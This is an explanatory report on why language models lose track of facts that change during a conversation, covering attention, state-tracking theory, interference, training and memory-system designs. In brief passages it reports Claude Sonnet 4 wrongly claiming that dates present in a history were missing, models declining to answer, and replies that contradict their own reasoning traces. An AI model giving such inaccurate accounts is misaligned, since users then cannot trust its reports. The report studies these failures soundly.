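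The leading models were much better at using earlier details than at revising their own work. The top score was 81.96% for using details and 57.50% for revision, and the average revision score was about 38.5%. This fits the finding that models in split conversations struggle to replace an early answer even after the user has repeated every detail. However, the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation, because there is no comparison with the same work requested in a single message.

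## What inside the models causes these failures?

An old answer can still cause failures after the user has replaced it, partly because of how language models process text. Researchers have also attributed these failures to a mathematical limit on what the models can compute, competition between old and new facts, the sheer length of conversations, and training. Support for these explanations ranges from a theorem to untested guesses.

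### Rereading a log

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The model scores each earlier token for how well it matches what the current one needs, then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of earlier token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the current token receives a weighted average of the information stored with the earlier ones.

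When a transformer writes the text to the babysitter, both 7:00 and 8:30 are still available to it. A booking program would have overwritten the first time with the second on Wednesday, but a transformer has no single field for Ana's dinner time. What it stores with each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so Wednesday's message can't change what it stored with Monday's "7:00". The model can register the change only in what it stores with later tokens.

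A model's attention can give an old entry in the context a weight close to zero, but the model has to get the weights right again for every word it writes. *Learning to Forget* (2026), a paper about outdated information in the context, slightly overstates this limitation when it describes attention as having "no mechanism for selective inhibition".

Some evidence suggests that models work out the current state only when they reach a question about it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) cites a study by Zilu Tang and others, which found that models combine state changes in parallel at that point instead of keeping a running total.

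### The shuffled cups

Working everything out at the end is hardest when each change depends on the ones before it. Suppose a ball is under the left of three cups, and someone makes three swaps:

| Swap | Ball afterwards | Ball if the first swap is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | Middle | Left |
| Middle and right | Right | Left |
| Left and right | Left | Right |

Missing one swap gives the wrong answer, and no single line of the log contains the right one.

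A transformer can still avoid going through the swaps one at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of swaps and found that the models learned one of two methods. One closely resembles an associative scan, which merges each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merges the results in the same way. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, so $n$ swaps take about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The other method first checks whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

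A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, but a given transformer has a fixed number of layers. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal turned this kind of limit into a theorem. They proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems if their components can count. Tracking five or more cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where the circuit may get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, no transformer can track five cups through an unlimited number of swaps in a single pass. (Three or four cups are easier and fall within TC⁰.)

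Nobody seems to have proved that the classes differ. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still treats this as an assumption.

The limit applies to a single pass, which produces one token. If the model writes "after swap 1, middle", its next step needs only that line and the second swap. The text serves as the record that the network lacks, but it grows by a line with every swap, which is why one Qwen3.5 model ran out of space at swap 817.

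### Most everyday changes are easier than cups

Ana's new dinner time simply replaces the old one. The November paper sorts changes into four levels of difficulty, which have rough everyday equivalents:

| Kind of change | As a line of code | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | `let x = 4` | A date of birth |
| Overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Dinner is now at 8:30 |
| Depends on its own old value | `x = x + 5` | Dinner is another half hour later |
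| Depends on other values | Swap `x` and `y` | Two guests trade seats |

When a value has been overwritten, the model only has to find the last entry. An idealised transformer that puts all its attention on the best match can do this with one layer. Ordinary attention spreads its weight more widely, and under stricter assumptions about precision it can't guarantee the right answer for inputs of unlimited length. A conversation with two dinner times is far too small for that limitation to matter.

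The paper's test, StateBench, includes all four levels. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on values set once or overwritten. On the other two levels, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The idealised transformer can solve the third level, so the theorem can't explain why models failed there.

The theorem therefore has little to do with most failures in ordinary conversations. Moving the babysitter to 7:45 takes one change and a couple of subtractions. A user who postpones dinner twice makes only two changes of the third kind.

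### Old values compete with the current one

Overwriting can still go wrong if many old values remain in the text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates, in mixed order, to 46 categories such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and the model had to report each category's last value.

Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 100 updates lowered it about as much as going from 3 to 30. At first, most errors were recent but outdated values from the right category. As updates piled up, models returned much older values and eventually some that had never appeared.

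Instructions to forget the earlier updates raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, as though that task was finished. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

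Wang and Sun also tried to rule out length as the cause by keeping the stream the same and varying how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% with two categories and below 5% with 46. Neither length nor the number of old values can explain that drop, because both stayed the same. The result shows that reporting many things at once is hard.

Guo and colleagues used a better control, comparing prompts of equal length in which the extra lines either updated the same variable or were unrelated to it. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without updates and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

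Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives the current value four times as much weight as any single old value, and chooses each value with a probability equal to its weight. With $k$ old values,

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{4}{4 + k}.$$

The chance of a right answer is 80% with one old value, 50% with four and 20% with sixteen. The current value always has more weight than any single old value, but the old values can outweigh it together. Guo and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that works this way. Real models have many layers and can concentrate their attention much more sharply, so the formula illustrates the problem but doesn't predict their error rates.

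They also checked whether the models had lost the current value. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, and applied it to cases where the model had answered with an old value. On average, the probe gave the current value a probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3% to 6% with shuffled labels. The current value was usually still readable in the last layer, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

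The strongest evidence comes from changing the attention itself. The researchers raised the scores of tokens containing the current value and lowered those of the old ones, leaving the model's weights alone. They also tried simply adding a reminder of the current value to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
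| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 42 | 99 |

In the first three models, redirecting attention corrected most of the errors, and applying the same change to random positions or random parts of the attention system helped less. Qwen2.5-14B hardly improved, perhaps because the researchers used a fixed adjustment for that model instead of tuning it to each prompt. Redirecting attention always required knowing in advance which value was current, so the experiment is more useful for diagnosing the errors than for fixing them.

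Mentioning an old value late in a conversation seems especially likely to make a model answer with it. When Guo and colleagues moved a remark about a preference, clearly labelled as past, closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 37% of the time instead of 15%, while GPT-4o never did. This could help explain why models do so badly on questions with false premises, which repeat the outdated fact at the end of the conversation.

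Newer models handle this competition much better. After 256 old values, and with brief reasoning allowed, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. The paper does report that more recent models fail on long logs, with GPT-5.6 Sol answering 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answering 18, though both got all 40 right when given the final state. But those logs record 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots, and each move depends on earlier ones, so the task is much more like following shuffled cups than keeping track of a changed dinner reservation.

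### When the user only implies the change

In those experiments, the user stated each new value. Chao and colleagues, who wrote the case of the cyclist with the broken leg, studied attention in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B when the user only implies that something has changed. They used up to 20 cases for each combination of conflict type and right or wrong answer.

The researchers measured attention from the question to the old and new chat sessions, and from the new session to the old one. They compared these with attention to unrelated neighbouring sessions. Attention from the question was clearly higher to both relevant sessions than to their neighbours, but attention from the new session was only slightly higher to the old one than to its neighbour. The models showed little sign of connecting the broken leg with the cycling when they read about the leg, which fits the idea that they don't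 make such connections until they reach the question.

The researchers then compared the two sessions directly, layer by layer:

$$r = \frac{\text{attention from the question to the new session}}{\text{attention from the question to the old session}}$$

When a model acted correctly on the new fact, $r$ tended to be higher, especially in the middle layers.

This is a correlation, and the researchers call their analysis "diagnostic rather than causal". A model may pay more attention to the injury because it has already identified it as relevant. Attention weights also don't show what later layers do with the information. The samples were small, and the researchers left out the false-premise questions because the models almost never got them right.

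A natural next test would be to redirect attention, as Guo and colleagues did. If increasing the model's attention to the injury removed the bike from the commute plan, attention would be part of the cause. If the bike stayed, the model would be attending to the injury but failing to infer how it affects cycling.

### Does length alone make models worse?

A long conversation also contains a lot of text unrelated to the question. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept a question and the sentence answering it the same and varied the amount of unrelated text around them. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and answer were less similar in meaning.

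Models did worse when the text included a sentence that almost answered the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate, and a misleading sentence gave the best advice from a college professor. Oddly, models did better when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences than when they left them in a coherent order.

The team also used 306 questions about past chats from LongMemEval. Models read either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All did better with the short version. Reasoning improved results with both versions but didn't close the gap. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer more often. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that two dates were missing from a history that contained them. The long histories included some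 misleading passages as well as unrelated ones, so length may not account for the whole difference. Hong and colleagues don't offer a mechanism.

Length explains failures at plain lookups less well now than it did in 2025. The leading models that Yen and colleagues tested found facts almost perfectly in 512,000 tokens. Length may still matter when the relevant message doesn't resemble the question, as with a story about a basketball injury and a request for a commute plan. In *Context Rot*, accuracy fell fastest for pairs like this.

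### What training leaves out

A model with ideal attention could still fail if training never taught it what to do when circumstances change. Most documents describe the world at the time of writing, and nothing happens between one paragraph and the next. A model can learn to predict such text very well without learning that two weeks may separate two messages. Researchers found that the year implied by models' verb tenses differs from the year implied by their answers, which shows how training text can leave a model with an outdated sense of the present.

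Post-training could add to the problem. If most of its example conversations consist of one question and one answer, a model gets little training in withdrawing earlier statements. If raters prefer replies that look complete and useful, training will favour guessing early over asking a question, such as suggesting a cycling route instead of asking whether the user's injured leg has healed.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Leading developers don't publish their post-training data, so outsiders can't count how many examples involve a change of plan. Later training improved models' results on TicToc and TIMEBench, so a model can learn the missing skill, but this doesn't explain why the skill was missing.

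StateBench offers a cleaner comparison because it includes recurrent networks, which carry forward a record, or state, and update it at each token. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) notes that an ordinary recurrent network can learn to track swaps with a single layer. In StateBench, a modern recurrent design trained directly on swaps learned them perfectly at the lengths used in training. The same design trained on ordinary text did no better than chance at any length. An architecture that can keep a record evidently doesn't learn to do so from ordinary text alone.

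The form of the problem mattered too. Small models with general training did almost perfectly on one version of the set-once task but close to chance when the same sequence appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. The difference probably comes from how familiar the models were with each format, since a limit on computation can't explain different results on the same underlying problem.

### Three guesses about the missed appointment

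Su and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model that has noted the date of a check-up may still tell the user to prepare for it. They did not test any of these reasons directly, but their results are relevant to all three.

The first explanation is that the model reads "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as if the user had written them today. The rise in errors after a longer gap is cited as support, but it isn't clear why this explanation would predict that rise. A direct test would replace "rest tonight" in the notes with "rest on the evening of 1 March". If the model still repeated the plan, the word "tonight" wouldn't be the cause.

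The second possible cause is pressure to be helpful. A user who asks how to spend the evening wants a concrete suggestion, and the most concrete material in the conversation is the checklist for the appointment. But the models didn't make the mistake when the user asked for advice as of a named date after the appointment, even though the same checklist was in the conversation. Pressure to be helpful therefore can't cause the mistake by itself. Researchers could test its influence by adding other useful material for the evening, or by comparing a model before and after the training that rewards helpful replies.

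The third possible explanation is that the model checks the clock as a routine and then plans its answer without using the result. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning traces, since in nearly all of them the model stated that the date had passed. Some models also gave outdated advice when the question included the date, and in those cases they usually didn't check the clock. The problem may lie between the reasoning and the answer, as it does in other cases where a model's reply contradicts its reasoning trace. Researchers could test this by increasing the model's attention to the sentence "6 May has passed" as it writes the answer and checking whether the advice changes.

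### Which causes could scale or training remove?

Larger models still have a limit on shuffling, but they can handle more swaps before they reach it. In principle, each extra round of merging doubles the number they can handle, but in practice it is easier to let the model write out its steps or run a short program.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models resist interference better. Wang and Sun found that larger open models resisted old values better, while the length of the context window made no difference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) repeated the experiment with 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value in the same stream. Size explained about half of the variation between models in recalling the first value, but only 6% in recalling the latest, which could be due to chance. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates. With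 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest, but the size of the gap varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for the first value and 170 for the latest, on a scale that runs to about 188. A transformer can therefore overcome most of the interference in this test, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell which part of the model's design or training is responsible.

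Chattaraj and Raj also conclude that reasoning models may be a poor choice for tracking changing facts, because OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for the first value and only 22 for the latest. That conclusion seems doubtful. A model would score about 22 if it answered everything correctly after three updates and nothing correctly after ten, and o4-mini had exactly the same score as o1. Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, scored 57. Such a sudden collapse could come from a problem with the models' output rather than interference, and it doesn't fit GPT-5's perfect results after 256 old values in the test by Guo and colleagues.

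Training seems a more promising explanation than model size for why models fail to act on a date they know. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash avoided the error that its predecessor often made. The cause is harder to judge when a new message only implies that something has changed, because researchers don't yet know whether models overlook the message or read it and fail to infer the change. More training on changing circumstances could help in either case, but redirecting attention would help only if models overlook the message.

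## How much do memory systems and external records help?

Developers can also change what the model reads instead of changing the model. If the context window held only Ana's new dinner time, the model couldn't confuse it with an old one. A memory system could do this, since its software chooses which notes the model sees. But most existing systems keep the old note alongside the new one and often retrieve the old one first.

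### Why a search brings back the old fact

A typical memory system works like this:

1. After each message or chat, a model extracts facts that may matter later, such as "Friday dinner at 7:00".
2. Software stores each fact as a note, often with a date.
3. When the user asks something, the software searches for the notes that best match the question and puts the top few in the context window.
4. The model answers from those notes, usually without the original conversation.

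*MemAudit* (2026) distinguishes between a memory system failing to record a fact and failing to retrieve a fact it recorded. If the fact has since changed, a system can avoid both errors and still give the model a note that is no longer true.

The trouble starts with the search. A small model turns the question and every note into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software then ranks the notes by a score called cosine similarity:

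$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the question and $m$ is the list for a note. The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, and it does not account for dates. If someone asks which team the cyclist Peter Sagan is on now, a note naming Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one naming TotalEnergies get about the same score.

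That example comes from *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), which took 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020 from the public database Wikidata and reported results on 468 of them. The top-ranked note was outdated for 53% of the questions, or 59% when the software matched keywords instead.

One obvious fix is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. Another is to overwrite the old note when a new one arrives. Murshed gave two models the top five notes under each method, with and without each note's year. The table shows the results as percentages.

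| Method | Top note is current | Qwen2.5-14B correct, no dates | GLM-4.6 correct, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B correct, with dates | GLM-4.6 correct, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Newer match first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Old note overwritten | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Ranking the newer note first doubled how often the top note was current, but it made Qwen2.5-14B's answers much worse because the old note was still in the list. When Murshed reversed the order of the list, the same ranking change improved the model's answers, so the model may have treated the last note as the latest.

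A closer comparison confirms that leftover notes cause wrong answers. Two methods returned the same top note for all 468 questions, but only one had removed the old versions further down the list. When the notes had no dates, Qwen2.5-14B got 98.3% of the questions right with the old versions removed and 32.7% with them left in.

Showing the year closed that gap completely. The model only had to choose the latest of several dated statements about the same thing. Timestamps helped much less in the tests where a model had to judge how long a hotel price stays valid and decide whether to look it up again.

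Overwriting an old note requires recognising that a new one concerns the same fact. Murshed's software did this by matching full names, but people don't keep repeating full names. When every later note used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the share of top notes that were current fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. A method that linked short forms to full names, in both the question and the notes, reached 83.1%. Pronouns and nicknames would make matching harder still.

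A simple rule can be enough when an update is stated plainly. *TEPA* (2026) reports that, on one set of such updates, keeping only the last value written gave 89.0% correct answers, the same as its own more elaborate system, while keeping everything gave 58.3%.

### What existing systems do with changes

Some widely used memory software doesn't apply even that rule reliably. Murshed tested three products that developers build into their own assistants, using 150 facts and Qwen2.5-14B to answer. Storing everything and searching by similarity gave 57.3% correct answers, and Graphiti gave 59.3%. Graphiti had marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search didn't use the marks. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the score rose to 89.3%.

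An older release of Mem0, which compared each new fact with the stored ones, scored 72.0%. A newer release without that comparison scored 62.7%. LangMem scored 83.3% with Qwen2.5-14B managing its notes but only 61.3% with the larger GLM-4.6, which tended to merge old and new values into a single history.

Which memory system does best depends heavily on the test. *EMIR$^2$* (2026) reports results for six systems on a benchmark of conflicting memories. LangMem scored highest on facts that change over time (49.7%) and Mem0 lowest (12.2%), but on conditional conflicts Mem0 scored 76.7% and LangMem 15.6%. *EvalMem* (2026) likewise found no overall winner among seven systems, but all seven scored lower on a benchmark built around changing facts than on an older test of conversational memory, by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

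An outdated memory can be worse than none. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that had to find their way past deadly squares using stored notes about the layout. With outdated notes, GPT-4o reached its goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no notes, it reached its goal in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Filtering out the notes known to be outdated raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points.

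All of this concerns changes that somebody recorded. A user who breaks a leg rarely adds that they can no longer bike to work. Chao and colleagues ran several memory systems on STALE, their test of such implied changes. Every system used GPT-4o-mini, so the differences come from the memory software. Each cell except the last gives the percentage correct, first for changes to the same attribute and then for changes that spread from one attribute to another.

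| Memory system | Old fact out of date | False premise | Acts on new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
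| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Only LightMem and CUPMEM, which the researchers designed themselves, beat the plain model with no memory system. The comparison slightly favours the plain model, because the researchers cut some of the unrelated chats to fit the history into its context window.

The 20 notes LightMem retrieved included the new fact in 77.5% of the cases with a direct question or a false premise, and in 67.8% of the cases that tested whether the model acts on that fact. Even when the notes included the fact, the model failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the questions with a false premise.

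Much of the failure happened earlier, when the new fact arrived. LightMem compares new notes with similar old ones, and in 60.5% of cases the outdated note was among the three it retrieved. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for updating, so it corrected about one conflict in fifty.

One user in the test lived in Seattle and later mentioned setting up utilities at a new place in Austin. When asked directly, the model answered that the user had moved. But when the user asked for resources in their Seattle neighbourhood, the model recommended some in Seattle. The old Seattle note had come first in the search results, and the highest-ranked Austin note had come tenth.

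### Settling the matter when the news arrives

CUPMEM has a model decide what each piece of news does to the old notes before anyone asks a question. It files notes under ten areas of life, such as health, location and transport, with several slots in each. For the cyclist with the broken leg, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A model extracts the new fact, "has a broken leg", and files it under health.
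2. The model predicts which other areas the injury might affect. Transport is one, so the software collects the old notes there, including "cycles to work". It also runs a limited search through everything else, in case the prediction missed something.
3. The model judges each collected note. It can keep the note, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. Here the last option fits best, since nobody has mentioned how the user now gets to work.
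4. When the user asks for a cycling route, the software treats "cycles to work" as history and blocks it as a basis for the answer.

This design raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, higher than any model that read the history directly. The largest gains were on false premises, where step 4 applies most directly. Scores for acting on the new fact without a prompt remained low, at 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores with no memory system. Even with correct notes, a model evidently may not apply them to a task such as planning a commute.

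GPT-4o-mini may account for part of that weakness. Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a newer Qwen model on 60 adapted cases of spreading changes. It scored 80.6% overall and acted on the new fact in 75% of cases, compared with 45% for their Static baseline. They had little reason to favor CUPMEM, since they were testing a rival method, TRACE, which scored 58.9%. The cases came from STALE, so the result shows that CUPMEM works with another model and when another team runs it, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of conversation.

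CUPMEM used about two million tokens per case in that test, nine times as many as the methods that used the fewest. That may be worthwhile for a user with a broken leg, but it would be wasteful for updates that people state outright, where TRACE's elaborate checks did not consistently improve results.

### One change through StateMem

Fan and colleagues built StateMem to handle the consequences of a change with less guesswork. A model reads each message and writes short units of state, noting which units depend on others. An ordinary program then follows those links when something changes. In the conversation about snack packs, it works like this:

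1. The shopper orders ten packs a week. The model writes unit A, "weekly amount: 10".
2. The shopper remarks that two weeks' worth is 20. The model writes unit B, "two-week total: 20", and records that B derives from A.
3. The shopper cuts the weekly amount to seven. The model marks A as superseded and writes a replacement, "weekly amount: 7".
4. The program follows the link from A to B and flags B as needing a recheck. This takes no further model call.
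5. The shopper asks how many packs the two-week order makes. The model receives the new weekly amount and the flagged total, with an instruction to recompute flagged values. It multiplies seven by two and answers 14.

The answer depends on what the model writes in the first three steps. If it misses the link in step 2, nothing marks the old total as outdated, and the model uses 20 in its answer as if it were current.

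StateMem got 36.3% right with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on StateMemBench, the team's own test, while the best alternative, a plain similarity search, got 20.5%. With Qwen3.5-9B, StateMem got 23.3% and GraphRAG, which searches a network of linked facts, got 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has to be fairly capable before it can use a well-organised state to answer correctly.

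They also removed parts of the design to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of StateMem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts facts only | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| Also marks superseded facts | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Complete, but without following dependencies | 37.3 | 22.2 |
| Complete, but without the instruction to recompute | 30.1 | 20.8 |
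| Complete | 36.3 | 23.3 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, marking the old fact as superseded brought the largest gain. Following the dependencies, the most distinctive part of the design, slightly lowered the overall score. It helped with values that needed recalculating, but in the longer conversations it lowered the score by 12.5 points on questions where the earlier answer was still right, because a system that readily treats old facts as outdated will also reject some that are still true.

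### The same idea in a single call

StateMem calls a model for every message, which means about 165 to 600 calls for conversations that fit easily in a context window. Fan and colleagues also made a version that adds no calls at all. It changes only the request for the final answer. The model gets the whole conversation along with whatever notes a memory system has retrieved, and must first write a trace of up to 250 words listing each relevant value and how it changed. It then answers under four rules:

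- Later statements replace earlier ones.
- A standing rule outranks a past decision, and applies to the current numbers.
- The model recalculates derived values instead of quoting them.
- A fact lapses only if something has replaced it or it has expired.

The researchers used their summarise-first setup as a control, with the same text, word limit and number of calls, to separate the effect of these instructions from that of rereading the conversation. Each cell shows the percentage of 60 questions answered correctly, first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then with Qwen3.5-9B.

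| Source of retrieved notes | Notes alone | Conversation and summary | Conversation and state trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28.3 / 25.0 | 56.7 / 28.3 | 71.7 / 56.7 |
| A-Mem | 33.3 / 23.3 | 51.7 / 35.0 | 75.0 / 56.7 |
| LightMem | 1.7 / 3.3 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 68.3 / 61.7 |
| MemoryOS | 1.7 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 25.0 | 68.3 / 56.7 |
| Keyword search | 21.7 / 20.0 | 48.3 / 31.7 | 70.0 / 56.7 |
| Similarity search | 31.7 / 21.7 | 43.3 / 28.3 | 70.0 / 56.7 |

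The one-call version raised the six systems' scores by 32 to 67 points. Based on the control, 15 to 32 of those points came from the structure of the trace, and the rest came from having the conversation and some space to work through it. With A-Mem on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, the summary added about 18 points and the structure another 23.

The scores in the final column barely depend on the memory system. LightMem and MemoryOS were nearly useless on their own in this test, perhaps because of how the researchers connected them, but here they scored about the same as the others. The retrieved notes apparently added little once the model had the conversation itself. The one-call version even beat StateMem, which answered 28.3% of the same questions correctly with Qwen3.5-9B.

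For a conversation that fits in the context window, asking the model to trace the relevant values looks like a better choice than a database of facts. The instructions add only about 155 tokens, though the model has to read the whole conversation, which was around 87,000 tokens in LongMemEval, the older test of questions about past chats. A stored state makes more sense when the history is too long to reread.

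The structure also mattered less on that older test. It added 12 to 25 points over the control with Qwen3.5-9B, but its effect with DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranged from a 5-point loss to a 5-point gain, so a stronger model may benefit less from the structure.

### Checking the reply before the user gets it

The designs above improve what the model reads, but a model can still fail to use a correct note. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) presents StateAuditor, a system that instead checks a model's draft reply for signs that the draft relies on an outdated fact.

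An auditing model could list the assumptions in the draft and compare each with the user's history. This works when the assumption is stated explicitly. GPT-5.5 found the false assumption in at least 88% of cases when the question mentioned the outdated fact. It found only 38% for open-ended requests, because a response can rely on an assumption without stating it. For example, a weekend plan can recommend Seattle parks without saying that the user lives in Seattle.

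StateAuditor therefore also works in the opposite direction, from the history to the draft. A model lists the facts about the user that have changed, quoting the old and new values. Ordinary code confirms that both quotations come from the history and that the new one is later. A model then checks the draft against each change and rewrites it if necessary. For example, it can correct a suggestion of Seattle parks because the user has moved to Austin, even though the draft never mentions where the user lives.

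On STALE, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, accuracy was 39.5% with retrieval alone. An earlier version of StateAuditor raised it to 68.6%, and the current version, which adds a list of changes, reached 73.6%. The current version improved most at acting on the new fact, where scores rose from 72.5% to 80.5% for changes to the same attribute and from 60.0% to 75.5% for changes that spread to other attributes. A control with the same evidence and number of calls, but no list of changes, scored 69.2%, so extra computation explains little of the five-point gain between versions.

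The quotation check did not measurably improve accuracy, because the model rarely proposed a bad change. The check also does not verify that the new fact replaces the old one. In a deliberate test of this, it passed all 290 pairs in which the quotations were genuine and in the right order but the later fact did not replace the earlier one.

StateAuditor had mixed results on other tests. On a test of changing preferences, it raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, but the control without the list of changes reached 41.7%. It made no real difference on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

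The full version has side effects that users would notice. When nothing conflicted, it still rewrote 80% of replies, mostly to add a question checking some detail, and three judging models rated over half of those questions unnecessary. A version that only repairs errors rewrote 3% of those replies and still scored 72.3% on STALE. The full version also adds six model calls per question. Sun and He estimate an average delay of about five seconds, which would be tolerable for a travel plan but irritating in a quick exchange.

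### Wrongly retired facts and home-made tests

A memory system that can remove outdated notes can also remove correct ones by mistake. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement and may rewrite or delete them. With GLM-4.6 as the reviewer, 98.0% of answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-14B, the method deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and searches returned no version of 13.3% of the facts. CUPMEM is safer in this respect because it archives stale notes instead of deleting them, so they remain available for later corrections.

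The most impressive scores also come from tests that the memory systems' own designers built. Chao and colleagues created both the STALE test and the CUPMEM system, though they chose CUPMEM's list of life areas without using the test's cases. Fan and colleagues designed StateMem to counter the same shortcuts they used to generate StateMemBench, and they describe its lead there as an upper bound. On LongMemEval, which others wrote, StateMem scored 65.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ahead of Mem0's 59.4% but no better than reading the whole history (66.6%). It had a clear advantage on questions about time, with 62.4% against 39.1%.

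These studies tested research prototypes and software for developers, not the memory features built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those features may be designed differently, so the studies' scores don't show how often these assistants will bring up a user's old address.

### Why coding agents cope better

Coding agents run on the same kind of model, yet in 2026 they complete very long software jobs with far more changes along the way than Ana's Friday evening. They look like a counterexample to much of this, but the difference is largely where the current state is.

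A program is stored in files. When an agent changes a setting from 7 to 8, the file contains 8, and the old value remains only in the version history, where the agent won't come across it by accident. The agent's context may still be full of earlier drafts and abandoned plans, but the agent can quickly reread the file at any time to see its current contents, without changing anything. Ana's assistant has no such file, only a conversation that still contains both dinner times.

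Tests catch many of the consequences that the agent misses. If it renames a function and forgets one of the places that use it, the program fails when it reaches that place, and the error message usually gives the line. This does the same job as the links in StateMem, except that the dependencies are already in the code, so no model has to record them. The agent also learns of the error within seconds, whereas a wrong time in the babysitter's message causes no failure until Friday.

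The agent also keeps track of the current state more easily because it makes most of the changes itself. A codebase that nobody else is editing stays as the agent left it, whereas an assistant may get no notice that a restaurant has closed or a train is late. Agents lose track again when someone else edits the files, as happened when Liu, Fang and Qian changed them just after agents had read them.

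Some of this would carry over to Ana's evening. A small spreadsheet could hold the dinner time and derive the babysitter's arrival from it, allowing half an hour for the taxi and 15 minutes for the overlap:

$$t_{\text{babysitter}} = t_{\text{dinner}} - 45 \text{ minutes}$$

Changing the dinner to 8:30 would then automatically move the babysitter to 7:45. But the model would still have to recognise, from a remark in the middle of another conversation, that the dinner cell needs changing. And the formulas would account for the babysitter's last bus only if someone had thought to include it. Software tests have the same gap. They catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, and they still pass if the user has changed their mind about what the program should do.
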